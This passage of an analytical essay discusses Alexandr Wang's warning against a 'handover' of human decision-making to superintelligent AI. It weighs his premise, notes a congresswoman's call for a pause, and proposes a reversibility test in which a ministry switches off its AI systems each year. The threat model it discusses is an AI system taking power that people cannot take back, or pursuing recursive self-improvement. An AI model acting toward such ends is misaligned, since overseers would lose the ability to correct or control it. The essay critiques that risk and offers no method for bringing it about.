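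Wang criticises a "lazy" way of thinking in the industry, in which people treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to build it safely. His objection would apply even to a harmless system that left people with nothing important to decide. In a post the next day, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he wrote that "this path is not inevitable". He added that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on all laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve people rather than to pursue recursive self-improvement.

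Wang's premise is weaker than his objection. He believes AI now has the intelligence to far surpass people in every field and lacks only practical things such as specialist know-how and experiments. He calls the Riemann proof the clearest sign of this, but skill in mathematics is weak evidence of skill in governing, and there is no agreed way to measure whether something is a thousand times smarter than a person. His remedy is also vague. He wants the whole industry to leave its "default path", but Free Press Journal points out that he doesn't say whether Meta is on it. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, was more specific when she shared the essay, calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA.

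The word "handover" is also ambiguous. If it covers every binding decision by a machine, a speed camera that issues fines automatically already counts as part of a handover. Wang's objection is more convincing if "handover" means giving up power that people could not take back. A ministry could test for this by switching off its AI systems for a week each year, with staff ready to step in, and checking whether it can still set quotas, pay pensions and answer appeals. If it couldn't, it would need to rebuild those skills before delegating anything else.
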